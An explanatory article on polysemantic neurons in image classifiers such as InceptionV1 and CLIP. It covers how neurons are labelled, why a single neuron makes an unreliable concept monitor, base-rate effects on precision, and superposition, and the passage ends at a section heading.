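# Polysemantic neurons as unreliable monitoring points in image classifiers

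## Using a single neuron as a concept detector

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through many steps of simple arithmetic, using millions of constants, called weights, learned from example pictures. Between the pixels and the final scores, a network computes many thousands of intermediate values, and the units that produce them are called neurons. Researchers have found that some neurons respond to things a person can name. For example, one neuron is active when a picture contains a dog's head, and another when it contains a wheel.

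Someone running an image classifier could monitor a neuron that is active for dog heads and treat a high activation as a sign that a dog is present. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to two or more unrelated things. A high activation in such a neuron does not show which of them is in the picture.

### From a picture to one number

Most image networks are built mainly from convolutional layers. Each layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network lays a filter over one position of the incoming data, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. It then does the same at the next position, using the same weights. The result is an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low or zero elsewhere. Later layers apply their own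 filters to the maps from earlier ones, which lets them combine edges and curves into patterns such as eyes and wheels. The last step, the softmax, turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The word "neuron" is used in different ways. Some authors use it only for the value at a single position and call the whole map a channel, while others write "unit" or "filter". For monitoring, the useful sense is the whole channel, because an operator usually cares more about whether the picture contains a cat than about where the cat is.

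That leaves a map, but a monitor needs one number, so someone has to choose a summary, usually the maximum or the mean. In a map with 14 × 14 = 196 positions, a small cat in one corner might produce a value of 20 at one position and zero everywhere else, for a maximum of 20 and a mean of about 0.1. A furry carpet might produce a value of 1 at every position, for a maximum of 1 and a mean of 1. The choice of summary therefore determines which picture ranks higher, with the cat far ahead by maximum and the carpet ahead by mean.

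Two networks supply many of the best-known examples. One is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It has 22 layers with weights and sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Seven such networks voting together won the 2014 ImageNet competition, with the right category missing from their top five guesses for 6.67% of the test images. InceptionV1's modules run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps. Module 4e, for instance, outputs 832 maps of 14 × 14 values each. InceptionV1 is old and small by current standards, but interpretability researchers have kept returning to it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew their examples in *Zoom In* from this network and reported having spent thousands of hours on individual neurons.

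Unlike InceptionV1, CLIP is trained without a fixed list of categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. In each batch of N images and N texts, training moves the lists for the N matching pairs closer together and those for the N² − N mismatched pairs further apart. To use CLIP as a classifier, one encodes the category names and picks the name whose list is closest to the image's. The image encoder can be a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer.

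### How a neuron gets its label

Training sets the weights of these neurons without anyone choosing what each neuron will represent. Afterwards, a person or a program works out what activates each one.

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and look at the top of the list. If the first twenty images all show dogs, researchers label it a "dog neuron". This method is quick and uses real photographs, but it ignores the far larger number of images that activate the neuron moderately.

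Feature visualization instead synthesises an image that activates the neuron. The procedure described in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static that activates the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognisable, so practitioners favour smooth images or images that still work when slightly shifted or rotated. The method is attractive because it separates causes from things that merely accompany them. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, it might respond to the dogs or to the grass, and the synthesised image should contain only what raises the activation. However, one run of the optimisation generally gives one extreme example, so a neuron's second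 trigger may never appear unless the researcher forces several runs to differ from one another.

Both methods end with a person looking at pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the step. They assembled a collection of images in which human annotators had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of more than a thousand concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For every neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. Everything above that level counts as the neuron's region, which they scaled up to the size of the image and compared with the annotated region for each concept. The score is intersection over union:

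IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region),

with both areas summed over the collection. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its score exceeds 0.04. This is a lenient bar. If the neuron's region and the concept's region each cover 100 pixels and share only 8 of them, the score is 8/192, or just over 0.04, and the neuron passes. The labels are nevertheless reasonable descriptions much of the time. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an earlier classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels that people had written.

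A neuron can pass the threshold for several concepts at once, but Bau and colleagues kept only the top-scoring one. This does little harm for counting interpretable neurons, but it is a bigger problem when someone later uses the label to name an alarm, because the label leaves out whatever else activates the neuron.

Newer methods replace the fixed list of concepts with language models. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026), a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the network under study processes them. The neuron's average activation on these pictures is the label's score. Over ten rounds, the language model uses the scores so far to propose better labels. On average, about a quarter of the labels found this way were missing from the predefined vocabulary. The procedure also keeps a ranked history of every label it tried, so a user has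 some chance of noticing a second concept.

### The monitor and its errors

A single-neuron monitor consists of a neuron, a concept label and a threshold. It raises an alarm when the neuron's summarised activation for an image exceeds the threshold, using no other information about the image. The operator takes the alarm to mean that the labelled concept is present.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a single unit to detect airplanes. Their network, VGG-16, had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels named places such as "runway" and "hangar" but never airplanes as objects. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer nevertheless matched airplanes. The researchers then tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not part of the network's training data, and counted a peak activation above 23.4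 as "airplane". This rule distinguished the two airplane categories from the rest with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy combines two rates that an operator would rather see separately. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of images containing the concept that raise the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of images without the concept that raise it. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the hit rate and one minus the false-positive rate, so many combinations of the two rates give 85.6%. Suppose for illustration that the detector errs at the same rate on both kinds of image, with a hit rate of 85.6% and a false-positive rate of 14.4%. Suppose also that airplanes appear in 0.2% of images, as they would if they made up two of a thousand equally common categories. The counts for 100,000 images would then be as follows.

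| | Airplane present | No airplane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 171 | 14,371 | 14,542 |
| No alarm | 29 | 85,429 | 85,458 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The monitor catches 171 of 200 airplanes, which sounds respectable. But only 171 of its 14,542 alarms are correct. That share is the precision, here about 1.2%, and nearly 99% of the alarms are false. The cause is the base rate, meaning how often the concept occurs in the images under watch. With hit rate h, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

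precision = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b)).

If half the images contained airplanes, the same neuron with the same threshold would have a precision of 85.6%. Hit rate and false-positive rate depend on the monitor and the kinds of images it is used on. Precision also depends heavily on how rare the concept is, and the concepts people most want to monitor tend to be rare.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, show the effect of a low threshold. They labelled the 64 neurons of a late layer in InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1, and tested each label on images from a web search. They confirmed the 32 labels for which at least 80% of the retrieved images activated the neuron. The neuron labelled "dishwasher" was active for 96% of dishwasher images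 and 25% of non-target images. The corresponding rates were 95% and 53% for "snowy mountain", and 99% and 78% for "fence". Across the 32 neurons, the median rate for non-target images was about 53%.

The paper defines the non-target rate loosely, but its statistical test treats non-target images as those retrieved for other labels, and on that reading these are false-positive rates. They look alarming partly because of the threshold. One "skyscraper" neuron counted as active for 51% of non-target images in a test where its median activation was 0.05 on those images and 2.91 on skyscrapers, so the threshold must have been close to zero. A higher threshold would have removed many of these false positives, along with some hits. The study does show that a high hit rate alone is weak evidence that a neuron detects a concept, since a neuron that is active for every image has a hit rate of 100%.

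The literature sometimes uses these terms the other way round. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the concept to predict the neuron's activity, so their "recall" is a monitor's precision and their "precision" is a monitor's hit rate. They also point out that the common practice of asking people whether a label fits the top-activating images measures only the monitor's precision. In their example, a neuron responds to dogs and cats but to no other animals. The label "animal" gets a perfect score because it fits every image that activates the neuron, even though the neuron doesn't respond to bears or flamingos.

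### Why watch one neuron

Monitoring a single neuron is appealing partly because it takes little extra computation. The network already computes the neuron's value, so the monitor adds only one comparison per image. Labelling neurons also takes little computation, since Network Dissection needs only forward passes through a trained network. The main alternatives, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, both require further training. A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a concept from all the neurons in a layer together, and a sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of networks for tabular data rather than images, cites this extra training and computation as a reason to ask whether single neurons might sometimes be enough. Choosing a good threshold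 for a neuron still takes labelled images, which slightly reduces the saving.

The other attraction is that a neuron seems to show what information the network uses. A probe is added from outside and may pick up information that the network carries but doesn't use, whereas unit 150 is part of the network. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter by forcing them to output zero. The four neurons most important for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing them cut the network's accuracy at telling whether a scene was a ski resort from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Silencing the twenty most important of the layer's 512 neurons cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

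There is also evidence that individual neurons match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do. In 2017, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer, so that each new axis blended all 256 neurons. The rotated layer carries the same information and supports the same classifications, but the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%, so training evidently aligns some concepts with single neurons.

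Neither result shows that a single neuron is a reliable concept detector. Silencing the snow neuron shows that the network uses it for ski resorts, but the network may well use it for other things too. The rotation experiment compares neurons with random mixtures, which are a weak baseline, and doesn't test how a neuron compares with a mixture chosen to detect the concept.

### Faces, toxic images and a child's-eye view

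The best-known early case is the "cat neuron" from *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011). The researchers trained a network with a billion connections on unlabelled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reproduce its input through a compressed internal code. Its filters do not share weights across positions, so each neuron is tied to one place in the image and there is no activation map to summarise. The researchers then searched for neurons that could tell faces from other things, using 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the best accuracy.

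The best neuron for faces reached 81.7% accuracy. With the same method, the best neurons for cat faces and human bodies reached about 75% and 77%. Only about 35% of the images in each test contained the target, so a detector that always answers "no" scores 64.8%. Compared with that detector, the face neuron removes roughly half of the errors and the cat neuron removes a little more than a quarter.

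The face neuron misclassified about 6,800 images. If all of these errors had been false alarms, the false-positive rate would have been 28%; if all had been misses, the neuron would have missed half the faces. The actual mix of errors can't be determined from accuracy alone. The figures probably also overstate the neuron's performance somewhat, because the researchers chose both the neuron and its threshold using the same images they scored it on. The neuron was a mediocre detector, although it was striking that a network could develop a face-selective neuron without ever being told what a face is.

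Some neurons in CLIP are closer to what a platform operator might want. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the convolutional versions of CLIP and found neurons that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". Other neurons are tied to sensitive subjects, including one they call "toxic", which responds to hate speech and sexual content.

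A content moderation system could use this neuron's activation, which the model already computes, to flag both abusive text and explicit pictures. But most moderation policies treat these separately, and a high activation does not show which kind triggered it. A museum's photograph of a nude and a screenshot of a racist slur could in principle produce the same activation. Goh and colleagues present the neuron mainly as a warning sign of possible bias, though they add that it could help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it.

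*Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, makes the strongest case for single neurons. It uses a model trained on head-camera video of one child between 6 and 25 months old, paired with transcripts of what adults said to the child. The study's classifier needs no training of its own. An automatic method labels each neuron with the best-fitting word from a list of about 30,000. To find which one of four images contains a rug, for example, the classifier takes the neuron that best fits the word "rug" and picks the image that activates it most.

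This method was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For words that the child had heard, it scored 79.5%, while the model's original method, which compares each image with the word through its text encoder, scored 36.2%. For objects whose names never occurred in the transcripts, it scored 76.8%. So the neurons held usable information that the model's original method did not extract.

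These trials are easier than monitoring, however, because exactly one image in each trial contains the target, so the neuron only has to rank the images correctly. A monitor receives images one at a time, most of them without the concept, and needs a fixed threshold that works for all of them. The test images were also unusually easy, with single objects on a white background, and some images from the same collection had been used to label the neurons. The labels given to neurons in the infant model covered slightly under half of the 200 object classes. An untrained copy of the network with random weights still received labels for about 28% of the classes, because the labelling method gives every neuron a word whether or not one fits. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels are spurious.

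In all three cases, a neuron carries real information about a concept. But none of the published results show how the neuron would perform as an alarm on ordinary images, where the concept may be rare and other things that activate the neuron are common. The results leave open how often such an alarm would be false, how often it would miss the concept, and whether a combination of neurons would do enough better that nobody should rely on a single one.

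## What makes a neuron polysemantic

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic, or pure, neuron responds to only one. Deciding what counts as "strongly" and "unrelated" takes judgement. Many neurons activate weakly for all sorts of images, so counting weak activations would make nearly every neuron polysemantic. "Unrelated" is harder to define because nothing in a network's arithmetic shows whether two concepts are related.

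Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on whether people regard the things it responds to as one kind of thing. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to respond to a head facing either way. These neurons compute "left-facing head or right-facing head", which is the same operation as the "cat or car" computed by a neuron for cats and cars, but people regard the two dog heads as one kind of thing.

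A practical test for a monitor is whether one label covers everything that strongly activates the neuron. "Dog head" covers heads facing either direction, so an alarm with that label is correct in both cases. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would need the label "cat or car".

### Four lookalikes

A neuron whose top-activating images look unrelated may still respond to one concept. The dog-head neuron, for instance, is multifaceted, meaning it responds to different-looking cases of the same thing. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied such neurons in a variant of AlexNet. They sorted a neuron's images into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started feature visualization from that average instead of noise. For the output neuron "grocery store", the results included rows of produce, a scene with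 a cashier and a storefront seen from the car park.

All these scenes had the label "grocery store" in the training data, but the network still classified some of the synthetic grocery pictures more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". A neuron that responds to both figs and storefronts is multifaceted if we label it "grocery store", but polysemantic if we label it "fruit".

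Other neurons respond to a low-level feature that unrelated objects share. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from module 4a of InceptionV1. A single optimisation run produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers forced several runs to differ, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges curving the other way, but they all had the fur texture. Real photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. The network had learned a mop-like texture that it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. Such a neuron would look polysemantic if it were labelled "dog", even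 though "mop-like texture" would describe it well.

Associative neurons respond most strongly to one subject and more weakly to things connected with it. Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to Barack Obama and, less strongly, to Michelle Obama. Another responds to Donald Trump and, less strongly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. A higher threshold can exclude some of these weaker associations. But the weaker responses can also differ in kind from the strong ones. One neuron tied to a part of Africa is most active for flags and country names, while its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. Someone who labeled the neuron from its top images would miss this.

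In the remaining case, the neuron responds to one concept that is missing from the list of labels. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection so that a neuron's label could be a logical formula instead of a single concept. The program starts with the annotated concepts and joins them with AND, OR and NOT. At each step it keeps the ten formulas whose regions best overlap the neuron's region, measured by intersection over union, and it stops at formulas of ten concepts. For one neuron it returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images share vertical rails, but nobody had annotated those, so the concepts in the formula seem unrelated.

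The same work shows how a single label can be too narrow. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", but the longer formulas showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

### Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts

The standard example of a truly polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* described it as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Olah and colleagues later described its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

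The 2017 article found these triggers by optimising several images at once and rewarding them for being different. In simplified form, the procedure maximises

(sum of the neuron's activations) − λ · (sum over pairs of images of cos(G_a, G_b)),

where λ sets how much difference counts. For each image, G is a table that records how strongly every pair of filters in a layer responds at the same positions. Two images with similar textures have similar tables and therefore a cosine near one, which lowers the score. For 4e:55, this pressure produced cats, foxes and cars.

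Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron computes "cat or car" rather than detecting a feature that cats and cars share. They considered one possible shared feature, noting that cat eyes and car lights might look similar. But if the neuron responded only to a pair of bright round spots, adding whiskers would not raise its activation, so the optimisation would not be expected to produce them. It produced a coherent cat's head with whiskers in one case, and chrome and the corners of a car in another. The neuron also responds to furry legs, which have neither eyes nor headlights.

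This evidence is good but not conclusive. *Feature Visualization* warns that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Such an artefact could explain a stray detail, but probably not a whole cat in one image and a whole car in another. The evidence is also stronger because the same test gave the opposite result for the fur neuron, where the details changed between images but the texture stayed.

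Tracing how each concept reaches the neuron provides a different kind of evidence. *PURE* (2024) examines a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. For each of the neuron's top-activating images, the method calculates how much the neurons in a lower layer contributed to the activation, then clusters the images by these contributions. The dogs and the mazes used different circuits, so the method could split the neuron into two "virtual" neurons with one concept each. Separate circuits are evidence against a shared low-level feature, but they do not show that the concepts are unrelated, since left-facing and right-facing dog heads also use separate circuits.

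### Curve detectors, the clean case

The best-documented pure neurons are much simpler. Module 3b of InceptionV1, an early layer, contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves.
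2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a detector strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed or slightly rotated ones.
3. Artificial curves activate a detector only near its preferred orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually fell silent as its neighbour became active. Together the detectors cover all 360 degrees.
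5. The weights leading into a detector amount to a readable method for finding curves, which looks for a smaller curve of matching direction at each point along the arc.
6. The later neurons that use the detectors respond to things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers set all the weights by hand according to this method, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

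The first four depend on which images the researchers chose or generated. Evidence from the weights can, in principle, reveal a second trigger that nobody thought to test. The researchers found no sign of one, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Olah and colleagues still do not rule out a secondary trigger. They conclude only that any other stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations. Inspecting samples always leaves some uncertainty of this kind. If someone looks at 300 randomly chosen images that activate a neuron and finds no second trigger, one could still account for up to about 1% of such images, at 95% confidence. A trigger that never occurs in the research dataset could also be common where the monitor is used.

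Even for a curve detector, the evidence of purity is strongest at high activations. One member of the team later sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the detector. The strongest activations came from curves, but over the whole dataset, clear and imperfect curves supplied only about 55% of the detector's total activation. Part of the remainder came from subtle curves that the labeller had missed, and part may have been noise.

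Curves are also simple to draw and rotate, which made several of the tests easy to run. The same tests take far more work for complex concepts such as dog heads, so researchers usually rely on feature visualization and photographs instead. Most of the neurons that an operator would want to monitor respond to complex concepts and have been tested less thoroughly.

### Conjoined neurons in CLIP

Some neurons in CLIP fall between responding to a shared feature and being truly polysemantic. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another that responds to actors and velociraptors. The concepts overlap superficially, in these cases through the spelling of their names, and the neuron also responds to other things connected with each concept.

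CLIP can read text in images, so the neuron might have started as a detector for the letters "Phil". If it responded only to those letters, it would be a text detector and should be labeled as one. But it also responds to other things. Another CLIP neuron, which responds to angels, also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. An outline of California doesn't look like an angel or share any letters with the word.

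A neuron that responds to both a winged figure and a map of California is polysemantic by the definition used here, because no single concept covers both. The spelling may explain why the neuron responds to both, but it doesn't help an operator interpret an alarm.

Goh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why some neurons respond to two things with similar names. The overlap could be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet distinguish the words, or the words may still be hard to distinguish in some situations. Conjoined concepts might also be easier to pack into a limited number of neurons, an idea related to superposition. Or the links might be coincidences, since each neuron responds to many things and, among thousands of neurons, some will respond to two things with similar names by chance. Goh and colleagues did not rule this out, and a list of examples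 can't settle the question without a count of how many such pairs chance would produce.

A related case comes from language models, though it has no direct counterpart in vision. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that respond to a particular written word. About 67% of them did not distinguish between the word's meanings, and only 0.1% were selective for one meaning. The paper argues that measures of polysemanticity mostly flag neurons of the first kind, which detect a word's form. A measure that compares meanings will count such a neuron as responding to two concepts, although the same text activates it in both cases.

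### How common polysemantic neurons are

Two groups have estimated the share of polysemantic neurons in vision models by inspecting random samples.

| Study | Network and layer | Neurons inspected | Polysemantic | Coherent | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18 trained on scenes, last convolutional layer | 128 | 31% | 69% | no such category |
| Goh and colleagues | CLIP, last convolutional layer | 50 | 18% | 76% | 6% |

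The samples are small. The 18% figure represents nine neurons, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 10% to 31%. The interval for Mu and Andreas runs from about 24% to 40%. These ranges overlap, so chance could explain some or all of the difference between the two studies.

The judge's decisions can shift the result even more. Mu and Andreas sorted their 88 coherent neurons into three groups. In 50 of them, the words in the formula were related in meaning, as with different kinds of tower. Ten responded to a narrower version of an annotated concept, such as water that is not blue. The other 28 were like the vertical-rails neuron: their formulas listed seemingly unrelated objects, but the images had something visible in common. A judge who read only the formulas would probably have called these 28 polysemantic as well, raising the polysemantic share from 31% to 53%.

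For some neurons, it is unclear whether they are polysemantic even after looking at the images that activate them. One neuron that contributes to the category "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The neuron might combine two unrelated concepts, or it might respond to bright white surfaces. The experiment shows that the igloo affects the network's output, but not which explanation is correct.

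The result also depends on the list of concepts. With a single concept per neuron, the average intersection over union in this layer was 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised it to 0.099, a 68% improvement that still leaves most of the mismatch between the neurons' regions and the annotations unexplained. Mu and Andreas attribute the gap to noise, errors by the neurons or concepts missing from the annotations. Some neurons could have further triggers that no formula built from this list can express.

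Both estimates come from the last convolutional layer of one type of network, and other networks may differ. Dreyer and colleagues compared several ImageNet models with an automatic measure. They take the images that most strongly activate a neuron, crop them to the relevant parts and use a separate vision model to turn each crop into a list of numbers. A clustering program then divides the crops into two groups, and the score is

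polysemanticity = 1 − cos(group 1, group 2),

where each group stands for the combined numbers of its crops. Two groups of dog heads would give a score near zero, while dogs and mazes would give a higher one. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the team's measures of interpretability, including this one, correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

By this measure, the narrow ResNet-18 was more polysemantic than wider networks, and Vision Transformers also tended to score high. Since Mu and Andreas used a ResNet-18, their 31% may be higher than a wider network would have given, although theirs was trained on scenes rather than ImageNet objects. However, the measure can count a neuron as polysemantic when it responds to a single feature. For example, the separate vision model would place a Komondor and a mop far apart, even if the neuron responds only to the texture they share.

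### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tests whether a neuron's triggers form more distinct groups than chance would produce. It uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a smaller image set, Tiny-ImageNet.

For each neuron, their program finds the 50 image patches that activate it most, and CLIP turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. A clustering algorithm then divides the patches into two, three, four and five groups. To choose among these divisions, the program calculates a silhouette score for each patch,

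s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the patch's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is close to one if the groups are tight and far apart, and around zero if they overlap. The program keeps the division with the highest average.

This average is the first of three components. The second measures how well the groups match the class labels of the images the patches came from. The third uses CLIP to compare each group with 1,602 short text descriptions and takes the gap between the best and second-best match. A large gap is taken to mean that the group has a clear name.

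Each component needs a baseline, because even random data can form groups. The program scrambles the data 20 times, for example by shuffling which patch belongs to which group, and recalculates the score each time to build a null distribution. It then measures how many standard deviations the real score lies above the null average and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means chance. The index is the product of the three numbers. A neuron at chance on all three components has an index of 0.5³ = 0.125. A neuron two standard deviations above chance on all three has an index of about 0.68, which drops to about 0.39 if one component is at chance.

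A randomly chosen real neuron from the network's last stage scored higher than a randomly chosen null case with a probability of 0.987. (The paper gives 0.599 in one sentence, but about 0.99 in the results table and introduction.) For the stage before it, the probability was 0.940. Scores were also higher in the last stage, where the median was above the earlier stage's 75th percentile. One high-scoring neuron had patches that split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage.

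There is good reason to treat these results with caution. The paper describes creating the null distribution for the silhouette score by rotating all 50 lists of numbers together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the silhouette score should stay the same, apart from any randomness in the clustering. Every neuron would then score near 0.5 on this component. But the paper reports that the component separates real neurons from null data perfectly, so either the program did something else or the comparison is faulty.

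The text component rewards groups that are each easy to name but doesn't check that their names differ. Two groups of dog faces could both clearly match "dog" and score well. If the groups also corresponded to two breeds with separate class labels, a multifaceted dog neuron could receive a high index.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by editing images. When they replaced the patch that most activated a neuron with another patch from the same group, the activation rose by 0.15 relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's other group lowered the activation. They take this as evidence that the groups cause the neuron's activity. But a polysemantic neuron should respond strongly to both groups, so the drop is hard to explain unless the pasted patch clashed with its surroundings.

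The rankings are also unstable. With 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the order of the neurons correlated at only about 0.42 with the original order. With a different CLIP model processing the text, the correlation for the text component was about 0.21. The paper sets no score above which a neuron counts as polysemantic, so it doesn't estimate how common such neurons are. Because the index uses only the patches that activate a neuron most strongly, it can miss a second concept that activates the neuron moderately, even if that activation is high enough to trigger a monitor.

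## How networks store more concepts than they have neurons

Module 4c of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars. Olah and colleagues traced the weights leading into it and found that they match windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, rather than forming a more refined car detector.

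The network had isolated cars in layer 4c before mixing them with dogs one layer later, so the mixing didn't come from a failure to learn the difference. Olah and colleagues inferred that polysemantic neurons are, "in some sense, deliberate". Nobody designed the mixing, so "deliberate" can only mean that training favoured it, presumably because it improved the classifications. They called the arrangement superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can distinguish activity caused by cars from activity caused by dogs, and the layer in between doesn't need a separate neuron for cars.

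The weights show directly that car detection is spread across dog neurons, but the explanation for this is a hypothesis. One traced circuit isn't enough to establish how many concepts the layer holds or whether it had too few neurons to give each concept its own. Still, the case suggests that later layers are not always better places for a monitor. On this evidence, the neuron in layer 4c is a better choice for detecting cars than the dog neurons that follow it.

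### Activations as sums of directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea into mathematical form. They assume that each concept has its own direction in a layer, meaning a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. If the layer has m neurons and represents d concepts, and concept i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction wᵢ, the layer's activation is

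h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d.

Neuron k holds the k-th entry of this sum. For a monitor that uses neuron k to detect concept i, the reading splits into two parts:

h_k = wᵢₖ xᵢ + (sum over all other concepts j of wⱼₖ xⱼ).

A neuron's reading combines a signal from the monitored concept with interference from other concepts. Positive interference can push the reading over the detection threshold when the concept is absent, and negative interference can keep it below the threshold when the concept is present. If a neuron has a weight of 1 for cats and 0.9 for cars, a reading of 0.9 could come from a clear car or a slightly unclear cat.

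A monitor can also combine neurons by taking a weighted sum of their activations. If the weights form a vector v of length one, each concept contributes its strength times v·wᵢ, where wᵢ is the concept's direction. When wᵢ also has length one, v·wᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 for that neuron and zeros everywhere else.

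A layer of m neurons has only m perpendicular directions, so if it stores d concepts and d exceeds m, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this theory, gives the minimum overlap. For directions of length one, the squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs of different concepts, total at least d(d − m)/m. With 10,000 concepts in the 832 neurons of module 4e's output, the typical cosine cannot fall below about 0.033, so some interference is unavoidable, but the minimum is very low.

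### Why so many directions fit

Directions chosen at random nearly reach that floor. The cosine between two random directions is a sum of m products, one per neuron, and about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum's typical size is 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two neurons but only 0.035 for 832. Ten thousand random directions in 832 dimensions form about 50 million pairs, and on average fewer than one pair has a cosine beyond ±0.2. The number of directions that can all be within a fixed tolerance of perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

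A network can therefore store many concepts with little interference, as long as few are active at once. If k other concepts are active at full strength, their small contributions add up to a typical interference of √(k/m). With m = 832 neurons, this is about 0.08 for 5 active concepts, 0.25 for 50 and 0.49 for 200. Shi and colleagues report a formal counterpart for the case where one fixed set of weighted sums has to read every combination of k active concepts to within a given error. The number of neurons must then grow almost as fast as the square of k, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of stored concepts.

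These figures apply to a monitor that reads all 832 neurons with the right weights, not to one that reads a single neuron. If every concept pointed in a random direction, each would have a weight of about 0.035 on any given neuron, and the neuron would respond to its labelled concept no more strongly than to thousands of others. But the airplane unit and the curve detectors show that training aligns some concepts closely with single neurons. How well such a neuron works as a monitor depends on how closely the concept's direction lines up with it and on which other concepts have sizeable weights there.

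### Why rarity makes interference tolerable

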